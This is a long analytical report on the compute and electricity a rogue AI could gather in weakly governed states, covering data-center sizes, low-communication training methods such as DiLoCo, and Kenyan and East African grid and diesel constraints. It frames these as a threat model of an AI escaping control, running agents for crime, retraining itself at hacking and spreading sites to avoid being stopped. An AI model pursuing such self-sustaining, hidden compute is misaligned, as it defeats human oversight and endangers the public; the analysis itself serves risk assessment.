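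Companies can't keep making training runs longer, because many already last more than 100 days and a model can be out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch AI therefore expects power to grow somewhat faster, at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, and the largest runs to need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Ostrovsky's more recent overview estimates that power about doubles each year and reaches 10 GW by the end of the decade, which is within Epoch AI's range for 2030. At Epoch AI's growth rates, if a run needed 100 MW in 2025, its 2026 counterpart would need 220 to 290 MW.

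The largest sites are already well beyond that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power and Abilene at 824 MW, with Colossus 2 in between. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 probably each exceed 1.2 GW. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. That would be slower growth than the recent trend, although companies may still announce larger projects.

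Smaller sites can still train models that would have been impressive a few years ago. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's, the leading model of 2023, every month. The site had about 370,000 H100e at the time, so each run would take roughly 16,000 H100e for a month. A 10 MW site could finish one in about seven weeks, compared with the 90 to 100 days GPT-4's training took. Better methods would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but it would still be far behind models that anyone can now download, so there would be little reason to train it.

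The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a new model. Ostrovsky reports that for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used less than a quarter of their research and development compute. Most of the rest went to experiments, many of them unsuccessful. A rogue AI could avoid some of this work by copying known methods, but it would need its own experiments to get ahead of the labs.

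Improving an existing model may take much less compute. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the compute goes to the attempts, which can be split across machines as easily as ordinary inference. Dean expected such later-stage training to take up 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026 and 90% by early 2027. A rogue AI that starts with a strong model could skip the most demanding part of training and still make itself better at, for example, hacking.

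### What each size of site buys

The table compares the two uses. The central agent counts assume new chips and 25,000-token contexts, and the ranges run from the counts for very long contexts to those for short ones. The last training column assumes the largest run of 2026 draws 220 to 290 MW for 100 days and that the site's chips are as efficient as those of the leading labs.

| Site | Agent copies, new chips | Agent copies, H200 chips | Time for a GPT-4-size run | Time for the largest run of 2026 |
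|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 21,000 (1,800 to 69,000) | 1,000 | 16 months | 60 to 80 years |
| 10 MW | 210,000 (18,000 to 690,000) | 10,000 | 7 weeks | 6 to 8 years |
| 100 MW | 2.1 million (180,000 to 6.9 million) | 100,000 | 5 days | 7 to 10 months |
| 1 GW | 21 million (1.8 million to 69 million) | 1 million | 12 hours | 3 to 4 weeks |

A 1 MW site is enough for AI agents to survive and commit serious crime. Even with old chips, it could run 1,000 agents continuously. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs together employ roughly 10,000 people. But the site could not train a competitive model in any useful time, and its agents would stay about as capable as the model they started with, except for any improvement from the modest further training the chips allowed.

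At 10 MW, the same is true of training a model from scratch, but the AI could run a large organization's worth of agents and use some of the chips to improve its existing model. This is probably the smallest size at which a rogue AI could pursue many projects at once and keep recovering from setbacks. A 10 MW site with H200s could run about as many agents as a half-megawatt site with new chips.

A 100 MW site could repeat the largest run of 2025 in a little over three months. By the time it had repeated the largest run of 2026, the labs would be training larger models, since the computation in their runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Under Greenblatt's slowdown scenario, if the labs stopped at their 2026 level, such a site could catch up in less than a year by copying their methods, or in about three years if it also had to repeat their experiments. If the labs were still advancing,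 only a 1 GW site could keep pace with them, and not for long, because the leading companies each use several large sites.

Lawful operators could run far more copies than any of these sites. With around 50 million H100e in the world by the end of 2026, they could run about 5,000 copies elsewhere for every copy at a 10 MW site, and about 50 for every copy at a 1 GW site. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models.

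Most of that capacity is busy with other work, so the ratio overstates the opposition a rogue AI would face. If governments and companies devoted 1% of the world's compute to finding and countering it, they would have 500,000 H100e. That is fifty times as much as a 10 MW site, five times as much as a 100 MW site, and half as much as a 1 GW site. By this rough comparison, a rogue AI with 10 MW could win only if it had a better model, if its opponents were slow to respond, or if it chose a kind of attack in which one success outweighs thousands of failures. With 100 MW, it could compete with its opponents if they made a smaller effort or organized it badly.

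A site's share of the world's inference capacity also shrinks over time unless it gets new chips. Epoch AI expects that capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its next generation, Vera Rubin, as from the GB300 when each agent generates 160 tokens per second. Even at 3.4-fold a year, a 100 MW site that received no new chips would have a smaller share after two years than a 10 MW site has today.

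## Whether training can be spread over several modest sites

A 10 MW site would need six to eight years to repeat the largest training run of 2026. Ten such sites have as many chips as a 100 MW site, which would need only seven to ten months, so a rogue AI without a large site might try to combine several small ones. Inference is easy to split across sites, but training is harder because all the sites have to work on the same model.

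### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to split a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of text. The groups then average their gradients, which are the changes they have calculated for the parameters, so that all the copies are identical before the next batch.

Suppose, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan do in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), that chips take 4 seconds to process a batch. If exchanging gradients takes another second, the chips sit idle 20% of the time. Over the public internet the exchange might take 60 seconds, so the chips would work only 6.25% of the time. The problem is much worse for larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V3 this way over typical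 home connections would take 5,000 years.

The links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits, about a thousandth as much. Ordinary training also assumes reliable hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, point out that even Meta's Llama 3 405B run, on 16,384 H100s in a purpose-built cluster, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

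A rich company can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run at 23 sites next to American gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each batch takes about 5 seconds, and the sites have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to keep the delay within 5%. Light crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is not an obstacle. Capacity is a bigger problem, because each link must carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times as much as the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Even so, the fiber and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

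Smaller versions already exist. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that runs two American data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster over 12 strands of dedicated fiber.

None of this transfers easily to a weakly governed state. The sites in Epoch AI's example aren't modest, at 300 to 800 MW each. Somebody also has to get permission for the whole cable route and keep the cable intact. Even in the United States, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because linked sites need more permits and can fail in more ways.

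### How DiLoCo works

The alternative is low-communication training, in which separate sites exchange updates rarely, so that ordinary links suffice. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
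3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start and sends that accumulated change.
4. The sites average the changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

The fourth step adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The developers found that this produced a much better model than plain averaging. The result still differs from ordinary training because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that sites can train for as many as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example from Kryś and colleagues, 500 steps take about 33 minutes, so a 60-second exchange leaves the chips working more than 97% of the time.

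Sites can also shrink the update by sending each number less precisely. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an update at 4 bits per parameter is 400 gigabits, which takes 400 seconds to send over a 1 Gbit/s link. If the chips trained for 33 minutes between updates and stopped during each transfer, they would be idle about a sixth of the time. Ordinary training at 32 bits per parameter would need 3,200 seconds, almost an hour, to send each update, and it would have to do so after every 4-second step.

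Averaging among eight sites by a common method involves 1.75 times as much traffic per site as with two, which raises the 400 seconds to about 12 minutes. A later version called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them one at a time while training continues. The chips then hardly have to wait, as long as the whole update arrives within the 33 minutes. In this example, a link of about 0.35 Gbit/s would be enough.

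The size of each update depends on the size of the model, not on the number of chips. A small site takes longer over each step, so it can use a slower link than a large site training the same model. A bigger model puts more load on the link. Each update for a trillion-parameter model would take 4,000 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s, not counting the extra traffic for averaging.

### Google DeepMind's test in four regions

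In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system divides the chips into groups called learners, which train independently. A separate program on ordinary processors keeps the shared model and collects updates from whichever learners are ready. The program can proceed with an update from just one learner, though it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. Each learner sends one twenty-fourth of the model at every step while it continues training.

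Eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model. Douillard's summary for Google DeepMind, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), puts the links at 2 to 5 Gbit/s and says that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper calls its own speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning conventional training between regions would have reserved more bandwidth. A more useful finding is that the scattered learners ran at about the same speed as learners in a single data center.

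The team also simulated how much bandwidth eight data centers would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model while keeping their chips busy 95% of the time:

| Method | If each step takes 1 second | If each step takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.84 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

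Another simulation tested what happens when chips fail. It assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58% if it could drop failed chips and continue, and 27% if it could not. Douillard compares the 88% only with the 27%, which makes the improvement look bigger than it would against the 58%.

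A 10 MW site has only about 4,000 chips, so at the same failure rate it would lose one about every two hours. The benefit for a weak host would instead be surviving power cuts, since the other sites can continue when one loses power. But a site that returns after a long outage has to copy the current model and the optimizer's stored data from another site, which together are roughly three times the size of the model. For 100 billion parameters at 16 bits, that would take 80 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s link. A site with a long blackout every day would lose considerable time to catching up, in addition to the blackout itself.

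Different learners can also use different chips. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% slower than the fastest, and the resulting model performed about as well as one from a system that waited for every learner. This flexibility would help weakly governed states, which may have to take whatever chips they can get, although the speed gap between an H100 and the newest chips is much wider than 18%.

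Quality held up well in these tests. A 9-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight in tests on a smaller model. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and even the 12-billion-parameter one has only about 1% as many parameters as Kimi K2.6.

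### The record for training over the internet

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one party coordinates several sites, and decentralized training, in which independent contributors pool their computers without anyone in charge. A rogue AI with its own sites would be doing distributed training, but most of the evidence about training over ordinary internet connections comes from companies trying to do decentralized training.

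In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing 5-fold a year. The largest decentralized runs still used only about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

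Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will catch up with frontier training this decade, mainly because the organizers would have to gather so many chips. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, was once faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. A network with its peak computing speed could complete a training run of about GPT-4's size in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains roughly $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips would have supported a frontier run in 2025. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly, and it is unclear who would pay for an AI network of that size.

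As of March 2026, the largest training run over the internet was *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Each participant needed no more than 500 Mbit/s of download capacity and 110 Mbit/s of upload.

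The updates were small because each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. Lidin and colleagues report that this method made the updates more than 146 times smaller. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data center. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the record-holder was far behind the best models of its time.

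The project also used little hardware. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips, or roughly 400 H100e. A single 1 MW site could have held all of them with room to spare, without needing the internet. The record is therefore good evidence that slow links can work, but little evidence that a group of sites can match a large one.

For comparison, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a more conventional project to train an open-source model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The plan was to train it for about three months on 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 generation, according to the Chinese news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026). Those racks need about 2 MW, and the run would use over five times as much computation as Covenant-72B's.

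### The efficiency cost of dispersal

The Covenant-72B training run spent only about 5% of its time waiting for updates. A bigger loss arises because copies of a model that train separately learn less from the same amount of computation, and adding more copies makes this worse. Epoch AI finds that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as ordinary training.

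By the same rule, ten 10 MW sites would train roughly as well as one 64 MW site, and a hundred 1 MW sites roughly as well as one 41 MW site. The largest training run of 2026 probably needed 220 to 290 MW for 100 days. Matching it in the same time would take about 45 to 65 sites of 10 MW, or 800 to 1,100 sites of 1 MW.

The rule may be too pessimistic for small groups of sites. Google DeepMind's models lost less quality with eight learners than would be expected from a 1.5-fold cut in compute, and Kryś and colleagues cite research in which the method performed better as models grew. For hundreds of sites, the rule is extrapolated far beyond the measurements it is based on and could be wrong in either direction. Rahman (2026) concludes that training across scattered sites is feasible but loses efficiency steeply as it approaches the frontier.

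DiLoCo also limits very small sites because each one must hold and train a full copy of the model. Avraham and colleagues avoided this requirement by dividing the layers of an 8.6-billion-parameter model among 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Training continued for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. But the run achieved only 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster and used about one-eighteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

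### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Every batch produces an update that all copies of the model need. Reinforcement learning updates the parameters much less often, because the model must first make many attempts at a task and a program or another model must score them. Kryś and colleagues write that the model may process text a thousand times for each update.

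Most sites in such a system only have to generate attempts. They send back text and scores, which are much smaller than a 400-gigabit update. A smaller group of chips, which can all be in one place, does the training and sends out the new parameters. The other sites still have to download these, but they can keep working in the meantime, because attempts from a model that is two to five updates old are usually good enough. A site that only generates attempts also needs less memory than one that trains, so older or weaker chips are more useful here.

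The largest decentralized example in Epoch AI's December 2025 review is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated attempts for its training, using four times as much compute as the machines that trained it. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralization was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

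Spreading training over several sites would help a rogue AI most with reinforcement learning, since an AI that starts with a finished model can skip pretraining. Copies of the model could practice hacking or persuasion tasks in parallel at several 10 MW sites, with little loss from the distance between them. The training would still require tasks that a computer can score reliably, and more attempts don't help much if the model never succeeds at any of those tasks.

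### What dispersal offers a weak host

Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number needed, as Kryś and colleagues stress. For pretraining, it increases the number. Every site also needs its own power supply, cooling, spare parts and repair technicians, so using several sites doesn't make staffing easier for a country that can't find enough technicians for one data center.

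Dispersal helps if the main obstacle is the amount of power available in any one place. A country might have 10 MW to spare in each of ten towns but nowhere with 100 MW. Several weak states could also host one site each, so that no single government could stop the whole training run. Each site would be harder to notice than a large campus, but more suppliers, employees and officials might reveal one.

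For a rogue AI trying to keep up with the leading labs, these advantages are too small to matter, since it would need dozens of 10 MW sites to match one company's largest run. They would matter more if the labs had stopped at their 2026 level. Ten 10 MW sites could then repeat the largest run of 2026 in about 11 to 15 months, assuming they had efficient chips and kept running, compared with seven to ten months for a single 100 MW site.

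## Electricity: national grids and on-site generation

Every site, large or small, needs a steady supply of electricity, and weakly governed states tend to have small grids that fail often.

### What a data center needs from a grid

AI chips lose value quickly, so owners try to run them day and night. A data center therefore draws nearly as much power at 3 a.m. as at 7 p.m., when households are cooking and demand in the rest of the country peaks.

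A site needs a line and a substation large enough to deliver its power. Kenya's grid, which has unusually good public data, supplies industrial customers at 11 to 220 kilovolts (kV), and lines at higher voltages carry more. One 220 kV line from a wind farm at Lake Turkana was carrying 288 MW on the day it failed in 2024. A line like that could easily serve a 100 MW site, but a 1 GW site would need four. Even a country with spare generating capacity may not have the lines to deliver it. Kenya's Government Advertising Agency quotes the head of KenGen, the state-owned power producer, as saying that two lines in the west of the country had exceeded 120% of their capacity.

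A grid also has to balance supply and demand from second to second. All its generators run in step, producing current at the same frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in Kenya and 60 in the United States. If a power station fails, the others slow down under the extra load and the frequency falls. Operators therefore keep some generators running below full output as reserves that can quickly produce more. If the reserves are too small, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can lose power.

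Kenya had such a blackout in September 2024. According to the energy minister's account in Kenyans.co.ke's *Energy CS Opiyo Wandayi Reveals Suswa Trip and Turkana Power Failure*, the Lake Turkana line failed, followed by a link that was bringing in 200 MW from Ethiopia. The country had been using 1,790 MW and suddenly lost 27% of its supply. Only western Kenya, which could draw electricity from Uganda, kept its power.

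The sudden loss of a large customer causes the opposite problem, and data centers are prone to disconnecting suddenly. On July 22, 2026, a power line failed in northern Virginia, and data centers there switched about 3,800 MW of demand to their own backup power within two minutes. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the event for PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. Demand across PJM's grid fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. According to PJM, the voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect.

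The utility's equipment had isolated the fault correctly. The data centers disconnected because their own controls protect the computers from even brief changes in voltage. *Incident Review*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how this happened in a smaller event in 2024. Some data centers count voltage dips, switch to backup power after three within a minute, and stay on it until staff reconnect them by hand. In the 2024 event, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and didn't return for hours, although no dip had lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

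PJM avoided a blackout in July partly because it has large neighbors. Wharton's figures imply that about 3,200 MW of the surplus power flowed into surrounding grids within half a minute. Kenya has no neighbors of that size. A 100 MW site would make up about 4% of Kenyan demand at the evening peak and 7% late at night, so if it disconnected suddenly, the shock would be at least as large, proportionally, as PJM's record event. A 1 GW site would make up 29% of demand at the peak and over 40% at night.

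Better batteries and controls can keep a site connected through short dips. NERC expects to require this in 2027, so even the United States has no binding national rule yet. A weakly governed state would have to write such a rule and get the data center to obey it.

### Why enough energy can still be too little power

Kenya's energy regulator, EPRA, reports in its *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) that the grid took in 7,807 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in the second half of 2025, an average of about 1,770 MW. Demand peaked at 2,439 MW in December. Power plants and import links could nominally supply 3,082 MW, over 600 MW more than that peak.

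Kenya's electricity demand peaks between 7 and 9 p.m., when its 210 MW of solar farms produce nothing. On a windless evening, its 426 MW of wind power would also be unavailable. If every other plant and import link delivered its maximum, the country would have 2,446 MW, just 7 MW above the December peak. Low rainfall had already reduced hydropower. President William Ruto said in November 2025 that Kenya was cutting power to some customers every day between 5 and 10 p.m.

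Kenya also wastes energy because demand is so low between midnight and 5 a.m. that geothermal plants, and sometimes wind farms, have to reduce their output. The lost energy came to 245 GWh in six months. Spread evenly, that would have run a 56 MW site continuously, but it was available only during those five hours each night, at roughly 270 MW. The surplus is shrinking as more customers use power at night, and by December it was down to about 100 MW during those hours.

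The average Kenyan customer lost power 3.5 times a month, for a total of 8.4 hours, against a regulatory target of 1.5 hours. A cloud company that promises near-perfect service would need backup power under those conditions, but a rogue AI might not, so commercial reliability standards are a poor guide to what it would need. A site without backup would lose about 1% of its working time to outages, plus the time needed to restart and any unsaved training progress.

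### The Microsoft and G42 plan in Kenya

In May 2024, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a $1 billion data center campus at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 km northwest of Nairobi. According to Microsoft's *Accelerating AI opportunity and climate solutions in Africa* (2024), the campus would run entirely on geothermal power. The Middle Eastern business news site Zawya reported that the first phase would have 100 MW of capacity and open within two years. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that G42 planned to expand the site to 1 GW.

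The $1 billion budget was far too small for a gigawatt of AI chips. At the cost per megawatt of Stargate's $32 billion Abilene site, it would buy 30 to 40 MW. Ordinary cloud servers are cheaper, but the gigawatt was always a distant goal.

Work on Kenya's $1 billion Microsoft data center did not start on schedule, and the developers had still not broken ground in September 2025. Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury to approve funding, but the Treasury did not. By May 2026, when the site was due to open, Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) described the project as unlikely to go ahead.

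Kenya's president, William Ruto, blamed a shortage of electricity for stalling Microsoft's $1 billion data center project. *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (Kimani, 2026) traces the argument to a speech he gave in Doha in November 2025. He told Kenyans living there that one data center needed 1,000 MW when the whole country had 2,300 MW, so "we have to shut down half the country." He repeated the point in Nairobi in April 2026.

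The claim is fair for the full 1 GW campus, which would draw 41% of Kenya's record peak of 2,444 MW, reached in January 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*. A data center also keeps running at night, when national demand falls, so at full load it would use about 56% as much energy in a year as the Kenyan grid does now.

The claim is misleading for the first phase. A 100 MW site would use 4% of the record peak demand and about a tenth of what the Olkaria plants already generate. Ruto also had a reason to emphasize the shortage, because he was promoting a plan to raise $38 billion for power stations and other projects, and he faces an election in 2027.

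People familiar with the negotiations gave a different explanation, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and the talks broke down because the government would not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* suggests that Kenyan businesses alone would not buy enough computing to justify the site, and that lenders increasingly want guaranteed income from projects in riskier countries. The Kenyan government had little money for such a commitment.

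Both explanations can be true. The grid made 1 GW impossible, at least for this decade, but the payment dispute seems to have delayed the first 100 MW more than the grid did.

Nobody has formally canceled the project. In May 2026, John Tanui, the top civil servant at Kenya's information ministry, said that talks were continuing (Tolomia 2026, *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*). Global Finance's *Kenya's Power Grid Limits Tech Growth* calls the project abandoned, and Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) called it suspended in August. In September, Microsoft put a government relations specialist in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead 2026) described the data center as the company's most stalled African project.

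Smaller projects in Kenya have gone ahead. According to Tech-ish's *Kenya Stalls $1 Billion Microsoft–G42 Data Centre Plan*, the Kenyan company iXAfrica opened a site with 4.5 MW of IT power in early 2025 and plans to add 18 MW. A subsidiary of the telecom company Airtel Africa began building a 44 MW data center outside Nairobi in September 2025.

### From Kenya to weaker states

Kenya is better governed than most of the states at issue. Its regulator measures outages and publishes the results even when they are embarrassing, and foreign companies build power plants there. If Kenya can't supply 1 GW from its grid, a state with a similar or smaller grid and weaker institutions almost certainly can't either.

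A weaker state might still be able to supply 100 MW. Microsoft needed paying customers, but a rogue AI would use the compute itself, so it would need another source of money for the site but not a government's promise to buy cloud services. Ruto also has to worry about voters, who would notice if their lights went out to keep a data center running. A ruler without that worry, or a bribed utility manager, could give the site priority over households. On a grid where people already expect daily blackouts, slightly longer ones might not attract much attention.

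allAfrica's *Kenya Tops East Africa in Power Demand and Renewable Energy Generation* (2025) gives 2025 peaks for Kenya's neighbors, from the same regulator. The table adds Mandera, a Kenyan town on the border with Somalia that has its own small grid, with generating capacity in place of peak demand.

| Grid | Peak demand | Share taken by 10 MW | Share taken by 100 MW | Share taken by 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
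| Kenya | 2,444 MW | 0.4% | 4% | 41% |
| DR Congo | 2,174 MW | 0.5% | 5% | 46% |
| Tanzania | 1,944 MW | 0.5% | 5% | 51% |
| Uganda | 1,176 MW | 0.9% | 9% | 85% |
| Rwanda | 262 MW | 4% | 38% | Almost 4 times the peak |
| Zanzibar | 131 MW | 8% | 76% | Almost 8 times the peak |
| Mandera | 4.5 MW (capacity) | Over twice the capacity | 22 times | 222 times |

Of the countries here, only DR Congo clearly counts as weakly governed, since armed groups have long held territory in its east. Its national demand figure also makes its grid look larger than it is, because the demand is spread over several regional networks with few connections between them. Rwanda's government controls its territory tightly, but the country is a useful example of a small grid. Somalia has local systems that serve individual towns but no national grid.

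Planners' rule of thumb is that a single power station can safely be no larger than about 10% of the grid. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, therefore tells countries that want nuclear power to study their grid early, since the grid limits the size and type of reactor they can use. Applied to data centers, the rule means that a 10 MW site needs a grid of about 100 MW, a 100 MW site about 1,000 MW, and a 1 GW site about 10,000 MW.

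By that standard, every national grid in the table could take a 10 MW site, and all but the smallest two could take 100 MW. None could take 1 GW. Ruto's target for Kenya is 10,000 MW of generating capacity by 2030, which would be only just enough for a 1 GW site. The rule is rough, and a site that could reduce its demand gradually might safely exceed it. The rule also assumes that the grid isn't already short of power, as Kenya's is every evening.

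### Generating power on site

An operator can avoid most of these problems by building a private power station. The best-known example is SpaceXAI's complex in Memphis. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, reports that the company, then called xAI, bypassed the grid with truck-mounted gas turbines and engines, and had deployed more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers. OpenAI and Oracle followed in October 2025 by ordering a 2.3 GW gas plant in Texas. A weak state's national grid therefore does not limit the size of a data center there.

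These American sites depend on gas pipelines, which many weakly governed states don't have, though oil fields that burn off unwanted gas may be an exception. States with a port can import liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. The Greek company Amaco has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data center in Mombasa that would run on imported LNG. It would operate independently of Kenya's grid, using turbines on a barge, as described in Mwanaspoti's *Greek firm Amaco partners with US energy giant*. The company is still seeking approval, according to Mwangi's *Kenya's $1.5 billion offshore AI data centre proposal*, so the project is evidence that investors find the idea plausible, but not that it works.

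A power plant is cheap compared with the chips it serves. *Kenya Plans $2.9 Billion Gas Power Plant Near Mombasa Port* (Herbling, 2026) describes a 1,200 MW plant, or about $2.4 million per megawatt. A data center site like Abilene costs roughly ten times as much per megawatt.

Getting the equipment is harder. Demand from American data centers has filled the order books for large gas turbines years ahead, and a small buyer in a risky country is unlikely to get priority. Diesel and gas engines are easier to find. They come in units of a few megawatts, and mines, factories and hospitals throughout the developing world already use them. Private companies in Kenya have 630 MW of generating capacity for their own use, though half of it is solar.

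The main difficulty with diesel engines is the constant supply of fuel. A large generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel. The table assumes that the site runs at full load, that a road tanker carries 35,000 liters and that diesel costs $1 a liter.

| Site | Diesel per day | Road tankers | Fuel cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 6,000 liters | One every six days | $2.2 million |
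| 10 MW | 60,000 liters | Almost two a day | $22 million |
| 100 MW | 600,000 liters | 17 a day | $220 million |
| 1 GW | 6 million liters | About 170 a day | $2.2 billion |

Diesel generation costs 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel alone, while Kenya's largest industrial customers pay about 13 to 16 cents for electricity. The difference would matter less for an AI site than for a factory. A 10 MW site with new chips would cost around $300 million to build at Abilene's prices, and a year of diesel would add about 7% to that. Fuel would be a bigger share of the cost at a site with old chips, which are cheaper to buy.

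Ten megawatts of diesel power is also well within what African utilities already manage. Kenya's public mini-grids, which run on diesel and some solar, produced an average of 10.5 MW in the second half of 2025. The utility runs them in towns such as Mandera, Wajir and Lodwar, hundreds of kilometers from the main grid. A 10 MW site would need about as much power as all of them produce together, but in one place.

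Tanker deliveries are easy to interrupt, however. In late 2025, jihadist fighters in Mali attacked fuel convoys from neighboring countries, and Bamako, the capital, ran short of fuel. A data center that needed two tankers a day might have got through such a blockade with a few weeks of stored fuel. One that needed 17 a day would have had to store more than 12 million liters to last three weeks. Foreign governments that wanted to stop the site could pressure its fuel supplier, and rows of running engines would make the site easier to find.

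An operator could cut fuel use sharply by combining grid power with on-site generation. In Kenya, the grid is short of power for about five hours each evening. A 10 MW site that ran its engines only during those hours would need one tanker of fuel every three days, at about $4.6 million a year. A 100 MW site would need three or four tankers a day, which is still a lot but conceivable. The utility would also have less reason to object, because the site would not draw on the grid when power is short.

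On-site generators can fail to start when they are needed. In August 2023, during a blackout across most of Kenya, a generator serving the main international terminal at Nairobi's airport failed to start. Travel Industry Today reports that the head of the airports authority lost his job over it. Running generators every evening would reveal faults early but also wear the machines out faster.

At 1 GW, diesel is no longer practical, and the realistic choice for a country without gas pipelines is to import gas by ship. A standard LNG tanker would keep such a site running for two to three weeks. The operator would need a port, a terminal and a long-term contract with one of a small number of exporters. A foreign government could pressure any of these exporters to stop delivering.

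## Surplus hydropower and flared gas

A site that runs on diesel or imported gas depends on constant fuel deliveries. Stranded energy, which a country has but cannot get to a paying user, might remove that dependence. An operator can put computers next to the source and send the results out over a data link, without building a long power line or pipeline.

Hydropower gets stranded when a country finishes a dam before the grid needed to carry its power. Ethiopia opened the 5,150 MW Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025. Jeff writes in *The dam, the miners, and the question of who electricity is for* that the dam can produce more than the country's grid can distribute. Only 22% of Ethiopian households had a legal grid connection in 2024, according to the Ministry of Water and Energy's *Ethiopian Energy Outlook 2025*, although about two-thirds of the population lives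 within 5 km of the grid. Low demand at night can also leave a surplus, as it does in Kenya.

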